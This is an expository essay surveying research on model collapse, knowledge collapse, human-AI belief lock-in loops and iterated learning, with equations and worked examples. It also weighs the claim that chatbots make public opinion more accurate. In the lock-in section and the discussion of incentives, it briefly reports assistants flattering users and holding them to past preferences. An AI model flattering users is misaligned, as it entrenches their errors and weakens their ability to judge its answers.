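Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, connects model collapse with Rogers' paradox. He distinguishes two ways in which a series of models can lose knowledge. Copying can drop something that is still true, much as in Henrich's account of the Tasmanian toolkit. Copying can also preserve something perfectly after it has stopped being true, which is Rogers' problem. One equation covers both:

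next q = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

Here q is the share of facts that the current model has right. The fresh supply, φ, is the chance that new human writing provides a given fact to the next model. The copying fidelity, σ, is the chance that text from the old model passes the fact on if human writing doesn't, and u is the chance that the fact changes in the meantime. The share eventually settles at

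q = φ ÷ (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

If fresh writing supplies 30% of facts and copying preserves 90% of the rest, the share of correct answers, q, settles at 81% in a world that never changes. If a tenth of facts change between one model and the next, q settles at 69%. About 12% of answers are then outdated, according to a companion equation in the paper. Without fresh writing, q falls to zero unless copying is perfect and nothing ever changes.

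Le first tested the fixed world with a very simple language program, which he trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then repeatedly on its own output. After twelve rounds the training text had lost four-fifths of its rare words, and a typical sentence began "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids". When 10% of each round's text came fresh from the book, the text kept about half its rare words, and with 30% it kept three-quarters. Keeping all the earlier text prevented the loss completely. These findings agree with earlier research on model collapse. Le also attributes the rate of loss to chance. A word that appears only once in a text can easily be missing from the next, just as a hamlet can lose the truth about searing when one cook moves away. A calculation based on chance alone came within three percentage points of the actual share of rare words remaining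 at every stage.

AI companies usually select which machine-written text to train on, but selection can make the loss worse. In a test with a small pretrained language model, keeping the half of its output that the model rated most likely preserved only 5% of the rare words after ten rounds, while keeping a random half preserved 57%. Choosing text because it resembles other text works like conformist learning, which favours whatever is already common. Le expects selection to help when text is chosen by testing it against the world, for example by checking an answer, but he did not try this.

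To study facts that go out of date, he invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned 200 of them hundreds of times each, another 800 a few times each and the remaining 1,000 about once each. Between one model and the next, each person had a set probability of moving to another city. Part of every training text stated the current truth, and the previous model wrote the rest. In some series, every model started from the same pretrained weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In others, each model started from its predecessor's weights. The table shows results averaged over the last five of ten rounds, when 30% of the text stated the current truth.

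| Chance that each person moves | Restarted: right | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: right | Inherited: outdated | Entirely fresh text: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Inherited weights helped a lot when nobody moved, because each model kept what earlier models had learned and added what it read. When people moved often, the inherited weights also retained many old addresses, so a model with a better memory can also give more outdated answers. The inherited models still gave more right answers than the restarted ones in every row, so this is not a reason to make AI models forget.

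The equation did well on part of this test. Le estimated φ and σ for the restarted models from the world in which nobody moved, then predicted the models' accuracy when people did move. For people with a few mentions each, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. The equation failed for the most-mentioned people, whose addresses the models hardly ever lost, and it described the inherited models poorly. The model he used has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and real facts don't all change at the same rate.

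Also, only some kinds of knowledge go out of date. When Le kept replacing the source text with newer scientific abstracts, the models did only slightly worse than when the source stayed the same. New abstracts add words and topics but rarely make older abstracts false. The physics of searing won't change either, but prices, laws and medical guidelines do. A chatbot that searches the web can find newer text, but somebody still has to find out what changed and write it down.

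### What it costs to find out

In these experiments Le decided how much fresh text the models received. He then built a population model in which people decide. Some of them pay a cost c to find out a fact and always get it right. The others ask the AI for free and are right as often as the AI is. Everybody writes down what they believe, and the next AI learns from that writing, together with some text that the AI wrote directly. With perfect copying, the AI's accuracy a changes according to

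next a = (1 − u) × (f + (1 − f) × a)

where f is the fresh share, the part of the training text written by people who found out for themselves.

People keep switching to whichever choice pays more, so the two must end up paying the same. Finding out pays 1 − c and asking pays a, so the accuracy settles at

a = 1 − c

With a change rate of 0.05 and a cost of 0.3, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the equation for accuracy then gives the fresh share:

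f = u × (1 − c) ÷ (c × (1 − u)) = 0.035 ÷ 0.285 = 0.123

About 12% of the text has to come from people who found out for themselves, the same share at which Rogers' snerdwumps stop switching. The average payoff is 0.70, no better than without the AI. In Le's simulation, the payoff rose after the AI arrived, while most people were still finding things out for themselves, then fell back as more of them relied on it. The model therefore predicts early benefits from chatbots, so those benefits can't show that it is wrong.

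The result doesn't depend on the AI's design. If finding out cost 0.1, the AI would be right 90% of the time, because nearly half the text would be fresh. At a cost of 0.6, less than 4% of the text would be fresh, and the AI would be right 40% of the time. So the AI would be least reliable on the questions that are hardest to investigate, which are presumably the ones people most want to hand over.

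When the AI writes some of the training text directly, more people have to find things out. If it writes 30% of the text, 17.5% of people have to do so to keep the fresh share at 12.3%. An AI that always states the majority view in its training text needs a larger fresh share, about 32%, because it keeps giving the old answer until the new one becomes the majority view. In both cases accuracy still settles at 0.70.

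The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same cost of finding out, and the outcome is much less bleak when costs differ. Le let the cost vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, kept the average at 0.3, and let the AI write 30% of the text. The AI's accuracy then settled at 0.81. About a third of people could find out for less than 0.19 and did so, while the rest asked the AI. The average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without an AI. Those who found things out gained nothing from the AI, but the payoff of a person with a cost of 0.6 rose from 0.40 to 0.81. An AI that passes on specialists' knowledge to everyone else can therefore make people better off on average.

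Checking the AI's answers also helps if the cost is low enough. Suppose people can test an answer at a cost of 0.05 and, if it is wrong, find out the right one for themselves. In the original case with equal costs, the population then settles into a mixture of people who check and people who only ask, with an accuracy and an average payoff of about 0.93. The mixture is stable because when more people check, the AI gets better and checking becomes less worthwhile, and when fewer check, the reverse happens. Checking has to cost less than c × (1 − c), here 0.21, to make any difference.

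According to the equation for accuracy, though, keeping the AI at 0.93 requires about 68% of the training text to come from people who checked. Even if the AI writes none of the text itself, about two people in three have to check, and if it writes 30%, nearly everybody does. How often real users check has to be measured, and Le has not tested the population results on real users or on trained models. The model also assumes that checks never fail and that the next AI learns from whatever people write, good or bad.

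### General knowledge and personal advice

In Le's model, people and the AI supply the same kind of knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish two kinds. General knowledge is useful to a whole community, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Personal knowledge, which they call context-specific, is about one case, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's plans for retirement. A good decision needs both, and they assume that personal knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

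People can add to general knowledge while solving their own problems. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug fixes her own system and also learns something that would help other programmers. She does the work to fix her system, and her contribution to general knowledge is a by-product, too small for her to benefit from it herself. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she gets what she wanted but no longer makes that contribution.

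General knowledge changes over time according to

1 ÷ (next X) = 1 ÷ (X + λE) + Σ²

X measures how precisely the community knows the general facts, and equals one divided by the variance of its estimate. E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world drifts between one period and the next. X rises with effort and falls with drift. For example, if Σ² is 0.1, λ is 1 and E is 5, X stays at 5. If AI cut E to 2.5 and nothing else changed, X would settle at about 3.9.

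But people also try less hard when general knowledge is poor. Understanding a patient's symptoms, for example, is less useful to a doctor who knows less about diseases. A fall in general knowledge therefore reduces effort further, which reduces general knowledge again. Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%.

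The critical value for the elasticity of effort with respect to reward is 4. When general knowledge is already very low, the reward for effort is proportional to its square root, while the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to its square. If general knowledge falls to a quarter of its level, the reward halves and the effort needed falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of exactly 4, actual effort also falls to a sixteenth, which is (½)⁴. With a higher elasticity, actual effort falls further, and general knowledge keeps falling toward zero.

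With an elasticity above 4 and an AI of moderate accuracy, a society that starts well informed therefore stays that way, while one that starts poorly informed loses its general knowledge. Above a certain level of AI accuracy, every society loses it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this loss knowledge collapse. Peterson uses the term for something less drastic, the narrowing of public knowledge towards common ideas. With an elasticity below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, but general knowledge still declines as the AI gets better at personal advice, and under a mild extra assumption people's long-run welfare eventually declines too.

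The AI's accuracy is fixed in the basic model, so its advice does not get worse. But in Le's model, heavy reliance on the AI makes its answers less accurate.

Because welfare may rise with AI accuracy at first and fall later, the paper proposes that a regulator hold accuracy at the best level by adding noise to the AI's personal recommendations. If general knowledge had already run too low, the regulator would first suppress the recommendations entirely until it recovered. The paper shows that this two-stage policy is the best among policies that eventually settle on a fixed limit. However, it ranks policies by their average result over an infinite future, so the losses of people who live through the suppression do not affect the ranking. It also finds that better sharing of what people discover always raises welfare, without requiring the AI's recommendations to be made worse.

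### Objections to the collapse result

Everyone in this model is alike and lives for a single period, so when the reward for effort falls, everyone cuts back together. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that human societies have long included people with other motives. Anthropologists estimate that roughly a third of adult women in every population they have studied are past childbearing age and still economically productive, and that these women put much of their effort into helping younger relatives. Robbins compares these women to senior doctors, lawyers and engineers, who can maintain a field's knowledge for the sake of their apprentices or their reputations, and who still have those motives when an AI answers beginners' questions.

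Suppose that, in the example above, everybody else stopped trying and these few people supplied a tenth of the original effort, 0.5 instead of 5. General knowledge would settle at 2, well below 5 but far from zero. As Robbins points out, Acemoglu and colleagues have an equivalent result. In one extension of their model, an AI produces a constant flow of general knowledge without human effort, and total collapse becomes impossible. But general knowledge still falls in that extension as the AI's personal advice improves, which limits the force of the objection. Experienced people would keep general knowledge above some minimum level, which would depend on how many of them there were.

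Other models also suggest that differences between people matter. Unequal costs had a similar effect in Le's model. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, copying raises a population's average success when people combine it with investigation and can specialise.

Total collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured for this purpose. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this one of their main criticisms in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They expect the elasticity to vary widely, because doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work has no such reason to keep making the effort. An elasticity of 4 is also rather high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that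 compulsory medical training probably makes doctors' effort less elastic.

Another of their extensions shows that the threshold is not always 4, but depends on how closely the two kinds of learning go together. If halving someone's effort cuts her contribution to general knowledge by only about 30% (the square root of a half is 0.71), collapse requires an elasticity above 8. If it cuts her contribution by 75%, an elasticity above 2 is enough. They offer this as evidence that their results are robust, which is fair for the general mechanism, but anyone applying the model to a real profession would have two unknown numbers to estimate.

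Kallel and El Louadi think the weakest assumption is that AI produces no general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has given biologists results that anyone can use. AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's fix into documentation that others can follow. If these contributions outweigh the lost effort, more capable AI would increase general knowledge.

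Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated both points. They let AI improve the pooling of human discoveries as its personal advice improves, and found that general knowledge still vanishes in the limit unless pooling improves fast enough. They also accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can verify the result, as in games and formal proofs. But their extension for such discoveries holds the rate of discovery constant as the AI's advice improves. The same advances might improve both, in which case the model does not determine whether general knowledge rises or falls. The objection is strong for fields such as mathematics, and weaker where a test takes years or depends on local facts that people have to collect on site.

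Kallel and El Louadi criticize the remedy of limiting AI's accuracy, because no company wants to make its own product less accurate and a general limit would need international agreement on something regulators can hardly measure. They think limits might be feasible in particular professions, but they prefer to strengthen the sharing of knowledge that people have validated. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that the model understates the danger, because markets reward private predictions about individuals far more than checking results and adding to shared knowledge.

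Some of this disagreement can be tested. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times, and tracking how much their members contribute to public repositories and documentation. If the model is right, contributions should fall most where people learn only to finish a task, and least where a licence or a reputation depends on real understanding. A fall in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fits the first half of that prediction, but people may have moved the same reasoning into private chats. A good test would have to include those chats and check whether people spent the saved time on harder problems and published what they found.

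## The view that users and models lock in errors

In the models of the last section, knowledge declines because people stop investigating. A society could also settle on a false belief while everyone continues to investigate, if people and AI systems keep repeating the same evidence to each other and count it as new each time. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that this will happen in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which a belief is dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Their examples include the belief that the sun goes round the earth and the acceptance of slavery, so the hypothesis covers values as well as factual beliefs.

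Suppose a cook weighs a few steaks on inaccurate scales and so wrongly concludes that searing keeps the juices in. She writes this online. A company trains its next chatbot on her post, among many others, and the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to agree with her. When she asks it about searing, she takes the answer as a second opinion and grows more confident, although nobody has weighed another steak. She then writes a firmer post, which becomes part of the next chatbot's training text.

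The loop depends on mistakes by both the user and the company. The cook thinks the chatbot reached its answer independently of her, and the company treats users' messages and ratings as if its chatbot had not influenced them. Qiu and colleagues think both mistakes are common.

### When the echo outgrows the evidence

The N agents in their mathematical model are one AI and its users. All of them estimate the same quantity, such as how much weight a steak loses in the pan, and each takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. Each agent keeps a private estimate, the average of its own measurements, and a combined belief, which also takes in what it receives from others. Users receive only the AI's combined belief, and the AI receives only the users' combined beliefs.

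Listeners give a belief more weight the more measurements it seems to rest on, after a discount for trust. With a trust of 0.1, a belief that seems to rest on 50 measurements counts as 5. The trust matrix, W, has a row for each listener and a column for each source:

| Listener | AI | User 1 | User 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |

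Here λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, which stands for how strongly the company trains it on users' preferences, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. If p lists how many measurements each agent has really taken, and q lists how many each combined belief seems to rest on, then

next q = next p + W × q

Some of what a listener learns from others came from that listener in the first place. Suppose an AI and each of its 100 users give each other's beliefs a weight of 0.2. One user's measurement enters the AI's belief with a weight of 0.2, and each user then picks it up from the AI with a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The AI learns from all 100 users, so the measurement returns to it as an echo with a weight of 100 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8. Each trip round this loop multiplies the weight by 4, and the fifth echo alone counts as much as about 205 measurements. If trust is 0.1 instead, the measurement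 enters with a weight of 0.1 and returns with 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the echoes stay the same size.

In general, each trip multiplies the weight by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the critical value is 1. Up to and including 1, everybody's combined belief approaches the truth with certainty as the rounds go on. Above 1, the probability that it does so is zero. At exactly 1, as with a trust of 0.1, people still approach the truth but become overconfident. In 15 simulations at each of three values, beliefs tended towards the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, and settled on a wrong value every time at 1.1. (The preprint prints the theorem with the symbol for the private estimate. This must be a slip, because an average of ever more independent measurements always approaches the truth, and the proof deals with the combined belief.)

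A chatbot with a billion users would exceed the threshold if trust were just 0.0001 in each direction. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI divided a fixed amount of trust among its users, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves, regardless of how many users there were.

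A locked-in belief in this model can also be close to the truth, since the theorem rules out only that it ends up exactly right. In the example with a trust of 0.2, the final belief gets three-quarters of its weight from the first two rounds of measurements. Those rounds contain about 200 measurements with independent errors, which largely cancel out. The final belief is therefore typically off by less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement.

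The greater harm is that later evidence has little influence. If everyone started with scales that read too low and got accurate ones in the third round, the accurate readings would never have more than about a quarter of the total influence on people's beliefs, no matter how long people kept taking them.

Users may also come to trust the assistant more as the loop repeats. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant stays close to what its user wants and so holds the user to preferences it learned in the past. Flattery makes this worse, because a user whose assistant never disagrees with her has no sign that she should overrule it.

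### A hundred simulated users

To test the idea on opinions expressed in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person had a view on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. One topic was whether people will remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she didn't step down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, which was also GPT-4.1 Nano and took its beliefs from the group. They then updated their views according to a preset level of trust.

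Opinions converged on all four topics. Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, opinions started in two clusters with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were tightly bunched around 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions probably explain part of this. They described the authority as having expertise, required agents to take an unambiguous stance, and barred them from calling the issue complex, which would push almost any group away from the middle. The agents also received no evidence from outside the group. The simulation therefore shows that the agents came to agree, but it doesn't test whether their shared belief would survive contrary evidence, which separates lock-in from ordinary consensus. Qiu and colleagues say they want to study this next.

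### What people asked ChatGPT about

They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through another website. After removing 97,809 conversations that looked mostly like automated use, they had a language model list the concepts in the rest and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity covers the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion:

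L = 1 − log(average of T ÷ B) ÷ log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. B is the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from what users wrote. If the two concepts never have anything in common, B equals T and L is 1. If they are always the same concept, B is 1 and L is 0.

The hypothesis predicts that diversity will fall over time, and that it will fall faster whenever OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data. The second prediction is more useful because most other influences on what people ask change gradually. A sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch is therefore a hint that the switch caused it.

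The first prediction held for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. Diversity among GPT-3.5 Turbo's users rose on the main measure and on two of the other five. For the second prediction, the main measure bent downwards at all three switches with enough data. At the last of these, an update to GPT-3.5 Turbo, four of the other five measures showed no significant change, and one of those four pointed upwards.

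A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, date, language and several other factors. Each update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure, which had data from 181 people, narrowly missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.07). On those two measures and the main one, the drop per update was small, at about 0.11 standard deviations of the variation that the analysis left unexplained. On the other three, it was even smaller or very uncertain.

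Several other causes could produce the same pattern. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the difference in moral and political topics. Users may have left for competitors, but those companies did not release their models on the dates when OpenAI switched versions. A new version might also be better at certain tasks, so people used it more for those and less for others. The rise in diversity with GPT-3.5 Turbo could have happened because people found more uses for a chatbot.

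A more basic problem is that L measures what people ask about, not what they believe. Two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views, and a user who stops asking about religion may have the same beliefs as before. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occur. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for some users.

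A similar worry about social media remains unresolved, which is a reason for patience. Researchers have long suspected that recommendation systems, which choose what people see, trap users in echo chambers. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials that found such effects, studies that found the opposite, and systematic reviews that reached no firm conclusion.

### When an AI averages everybody's beliefs

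*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop with a simpler kind of learner. (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar worked on both this paper and the last section's model of general and personal knowledge.) Each person starts with one piece of evidence and gets no more. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs they hear, until everybody agrees. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the plain average of everyone's original evidence, which is the best estimate anyone could make.

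Even without AI, a population's consensus can differ from what its evidence supports. For example, a population might have a majority of 200 people and a minority of 100, with links ten times as likely within a group as between groups. The majority has two-thirds of the evidence, so its evidence ought to determine 67% of the consensus. It determines 78% instead, because members of the majority mostly hear one another, while the minority hears a good deal from the majority.

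The AI's answer, a, changes according to

next a = r × a + (1 − r) × m

where m is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and r is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps. A low r means fast retraining. The weights in m reflect how much of the training text each group supplies, and people mix the AI's answer into their own beliefs. The table applies this to the two groups, with one group giving the AI half the weight in its beliefs and the other group 5%.

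| Retraining | Majority's share of training text | Majority's influence if the minority relies more on AI | Majority's influence if the majority relies more on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (r = 0.1) | 67% | 83% | 59% |
| Fast (r = 0.1) | 45% | 76% | 46% |
| Slow (r = 0.9) | 67% | 76% | 64% |

The AI improves on the majority's 78% influence if that influence ends up between 56% and 78%. With fast retraining, the majority's share of the training text must be below about 50% when the minority relies more on AI, and above about 62% when the majority does. No share meets both requirements, and a share proportional to the majority's size fails when the minority relies more on AI. With slow retraining, the proportional share works in both cases.

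Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove this more generally for strongly segregated groups. They suppose a developer has to choose the training weights without knowing exactly how segregated the groups are or who relies on the AI. If retraining is faster than a certain limit, no range of weights is sure to beat having no AI. They prove that an AI always exceeds this limit if it keeps half or less of its old answer in each round.

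They explain that a fast AI tracks current beliefs, which already reflect who listens to whom, and feeds that distortion back to everybody. A slow AI keeps most of its first answer, which in this model is an average of the original evidence from before anyone talked. Slowness is harmless here only because no new evidence arrives. Outside the model, an AI that rarely updates keeps giving outdated facts, as in Le's experiments.

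The theorem is also very demanding, because the weights must work for every possible pattern of reliance on AI. If the developer knows the pattern and the degree of segregation, some range of weights always does at least as well as having no AI, and AI companies know a good deal about who uses their products. But the developer needs to know more than that the training text underrepresents a minority. If both groups rely on the AI equally and only a little, giving the minority more than half the weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels.

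### One AI for every topic

The same paper compares a single global AI with local aggregators, which could be specialised AI models or local newspapers. Suppose the majority knows about farming and the minority about fishing. The right answer on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. Without any aggregator, the consensus is 0.78 on farming and 0.22 on fishing, so the learning gaps are 0.22 and 0.78.

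Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group also relies on it more than the other group does. If the informed group gives it a weight of 30%, the other group gives it 10%, and r is 0.5, the gaps shrink to 0.09 for farming and 0.37 for fishing.

The global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so each group has the same influence on farming as on fishing. The two groups' influences add up to 1, so the global AI's gaps on the two topics must also add up to 1. The local gaps add up to only 0.46, so the global AI must do worse on at least one topic. If its gap on farming matched the local gap of 0.09, its gap on fishing would be 0.91.

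This result depends more on the fixed weights than on the size of the system. It would not apply to a global chatbot that gave fishing communities more weight on fishing and farmers more weight on farming. Fishing communities presumably write more about fishing than farmers do, so ordinary training text already weights the groups this way to some extent. The theorem is most relevant where one group writes most of the text even on subjects that another group knows better.

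### Learners' own leanings

Early evidence lasts too long in the lock-in model, but it can vanish altogether in a chain of learners. In iterated learning, each person learns from what the previous learner said or did, then teaches the next. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs correctly on what they hear, converges to the learners' prior, which is what they assumed before hearing anything. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) gives the example of people passing on Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages, who would be teaching each other English after enough links.

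Suppose every newcomer to a kitchen starts out 80% sure that searing seals in the juices, because it sounds right. She hears one remark from the previous cook, which reflects that cook's belief nine times out of ten. She updates correctly, then adopts each belief with the probability she now gives it. If the first cook knows the truth, the chance that the next one believes the myth is 37%. For the next three cooks it is 57%, 68% and 74%, and it keeps rising towards 80%. If the first cook believes the myth, the chance falls towards the same 80%, so the first cook's belief makes no difference in the long run.

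People behave much like this in experiments. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes one from 2007 in which chains of participants learned how one quantity depends on another, each passing it on to the next. The relationship turned into a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever it was at the start. In another experiment the paper describes, chains of learners produced degenerate languages unless they also had to use the language to communicate, so practical use can protect some of what a chain passes on.

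An AI model also has leanings, and it can appear at many links in a chain. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to reveal those leanings, though it notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work in which non-Bayesian learners drifted in the same way. This suggests another explanation for the simulation with 100 agents, in which one language model played all the agents and the authority. The groups may have drifted towards that model's opinions, whether or not confidence built up. Running the same topic from opposite starting majorities would help separate the two explanations.

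Outside evidence weakens the drift but doesn't stop it. If one newcomer in five weighed the steaks and learned the truth for certain, the myth's share in the example would settle at 52% instead of 80%.

### How closed is the loop?

How far these results apply depends on how much of an AI's training material comes from people whom AI has already taught. The share of AI-written text online is a poor measure of this, because it includes pages that companies throw out before training and leaves out pages that people wrote themselves after learning from a chatbot. Companies also publish too little about their training text for outsiders to work out how much of it is AI-written.

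Companies can filter out machine-written text, keep text from before chatbots, or pay people to write new text. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that these measures can keep the training data clean but can't restore the independence of the people who produce it. If a cook learns the searing myth from a chatbot and repeats it on her blog in her own words, no filter for AI text will catch it. Text from before 2022 avoids the problem, but it goes out of date. Filtering web pages also doesn't affect users' ratings of answers, which are the main way users' beliefs get back to the AI in the lock-in model.

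Filtering could still weaken the loop. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2, each trip around the loop multiplies an echo by 4, so a company would have to remove three-quarters of the AI-influenced weight to bring that factor down to 1. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot, so it is unknown whether real filters remove close to that much.

A more direct remedy is to record where each report came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to use such records, so that the models would count several reports of one observation only once. Compared with ordinary training on the same task, this cut the drift in the models' confidence after eight rounds of repetition by about 90% and their errors in responding to new evidence by more than 40%. But the researchers supplied the records, and in practice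 a blog post rarely mentions that its author got an idea from a chatbot.

Training on tasks with checkable answers also brings in information from outside the loop between users and models. A company can let a model attempt a mathematical proof or a piece of code, have a computer test the result, and reward only what passes. Qiu and colleagues mention abilities that AI acquires independently of people, along with human fact-checking, as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are. In their model, more ordinary measurements would not be enough, because everybody already takes a new one in each round and, above the threshold, the echoes still outgrow them. An automatic test, however, rejects a wrong answer no matter how many people believe it or how confidently.

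That protection covers only questions that a computer can test. A computer can reject a faulty proof even if every user likes it. Testing a claim about searing would require somebody to weigh steaks, and there is no test for a claim about a judge's legacy. On questions like these, the AI depends on what people write and which answers they prefer, so lock-in is most plausible there.

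## The view that AI makes beliefs more accurate

In the models of narrowing, knowledge collapse and lock-in, the alternative to AI is a society in which people investigate and learn from one another. Some writers on politics and the media think the realistic alternative is social media. Someone who wonders whether vaccines cause autism probably won't read the medical studies, and a chatbot's answer is likely to be more accurate than what she would find in her feed. If they are right, AI could make a society's beliefs more accurate even while making them less varied.

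The British philosopher Dan Williams made this case in March 2026 in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models move some of it back. He calls this effect "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to him.

### Expert opinion without the expert

Williams gives two reasons why chatbots might succeed where human experts have failed, in a passage that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times. One is that they can "rapidly deploy encyclopaedic knowledge to answer people's idiosyncratic questions". Someone who suspects a link between vaccines and autism can ask a chatbot about the particular story that worries her, hear what evidence there is, and keep asking, which she can't do with an article written for the general public.

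The other reason is that chatbots are polite. Williams thinks experts who try to educate the public often seem condescending, and sometimes are, which makes it humiliating to agree with them. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that chatbot conversations are usually private, so people can change their minds without embarrassing themselves in front of others. Trials in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories partly support this.

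Williams also thinks AI companies profit from being accurate. Social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, and false claims can do that as well as true ones. AI companies aim to sell expert-level intelligence, and Williams argues that this goal "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). For example, Vox says a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. Vox considers it hard to bias some of a model's answers without making others worse, though a company could in principle make a model that is accurate for work but flattering in personal use.

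This incentive is strongest where customers can find out that an answer was wrong. A law firm finds out when its opponents check the citations. But a cook who learns from a chatbot that searing seals in a steak's juices still gets a good steak, so she doesn't notice the error and renews her subscription. The argument therefore relies on accuracy carrying over from questions that customers can check to questions they can't, and a company that depends on advertising has less reason to care whether it does.

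Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, expects chatbots to push "people's senses of reality closer together". He classes the printing press and social media as diverging media, which expose people to a wider range of accounts, and American television news as a converging medium. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. All three relied on official sources and took a similar approach, so viewers effectively had at most three teachers, and arguably closer to one.

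Matthews's main example of AI as a converging medium is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car, and Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Grok told users who asked that she had not. Matthews reports that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers, which he attributes to their very similar training data.

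Smith also expects AI to bring people's beliefs closer together, but for a somewhat different reason. Models are trained on writing by both Democrats and Republicans, so he thinks users get something close to the national average. He notes that making beliefs more alike is a different task from making them accurate. The average of what people write can differ from expert opinion. If most cooks who write about searing repeat the myth, a model that averaged their writing would repeat it too. For AI to make beliefs more accurate, companies have to train it to prefer reliable sources to common ones. Williams thinks the market rewards them for doing so.

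He cites research by Renault and colleagues (2026) on fact-checks that X users requested from the chatbots Grok and Perplexity during 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time, and versions of Grok that ran outside X agreed with them about as often. Today's models are more capable, but that can't solve the whole problem, because if professionals disagree on about a third of the posts, there is often no consensus for a chatbot to pass on.

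Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says that it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. He expects AI to matter only "at the margin", Hvylya reports in another article. He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in the media.

### Burn-Murdoch's test

The data journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea for the *Financial Times* in March 2026. According to Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had chatbots each discuss every topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched simulated users to chatbots using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters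 prefer.

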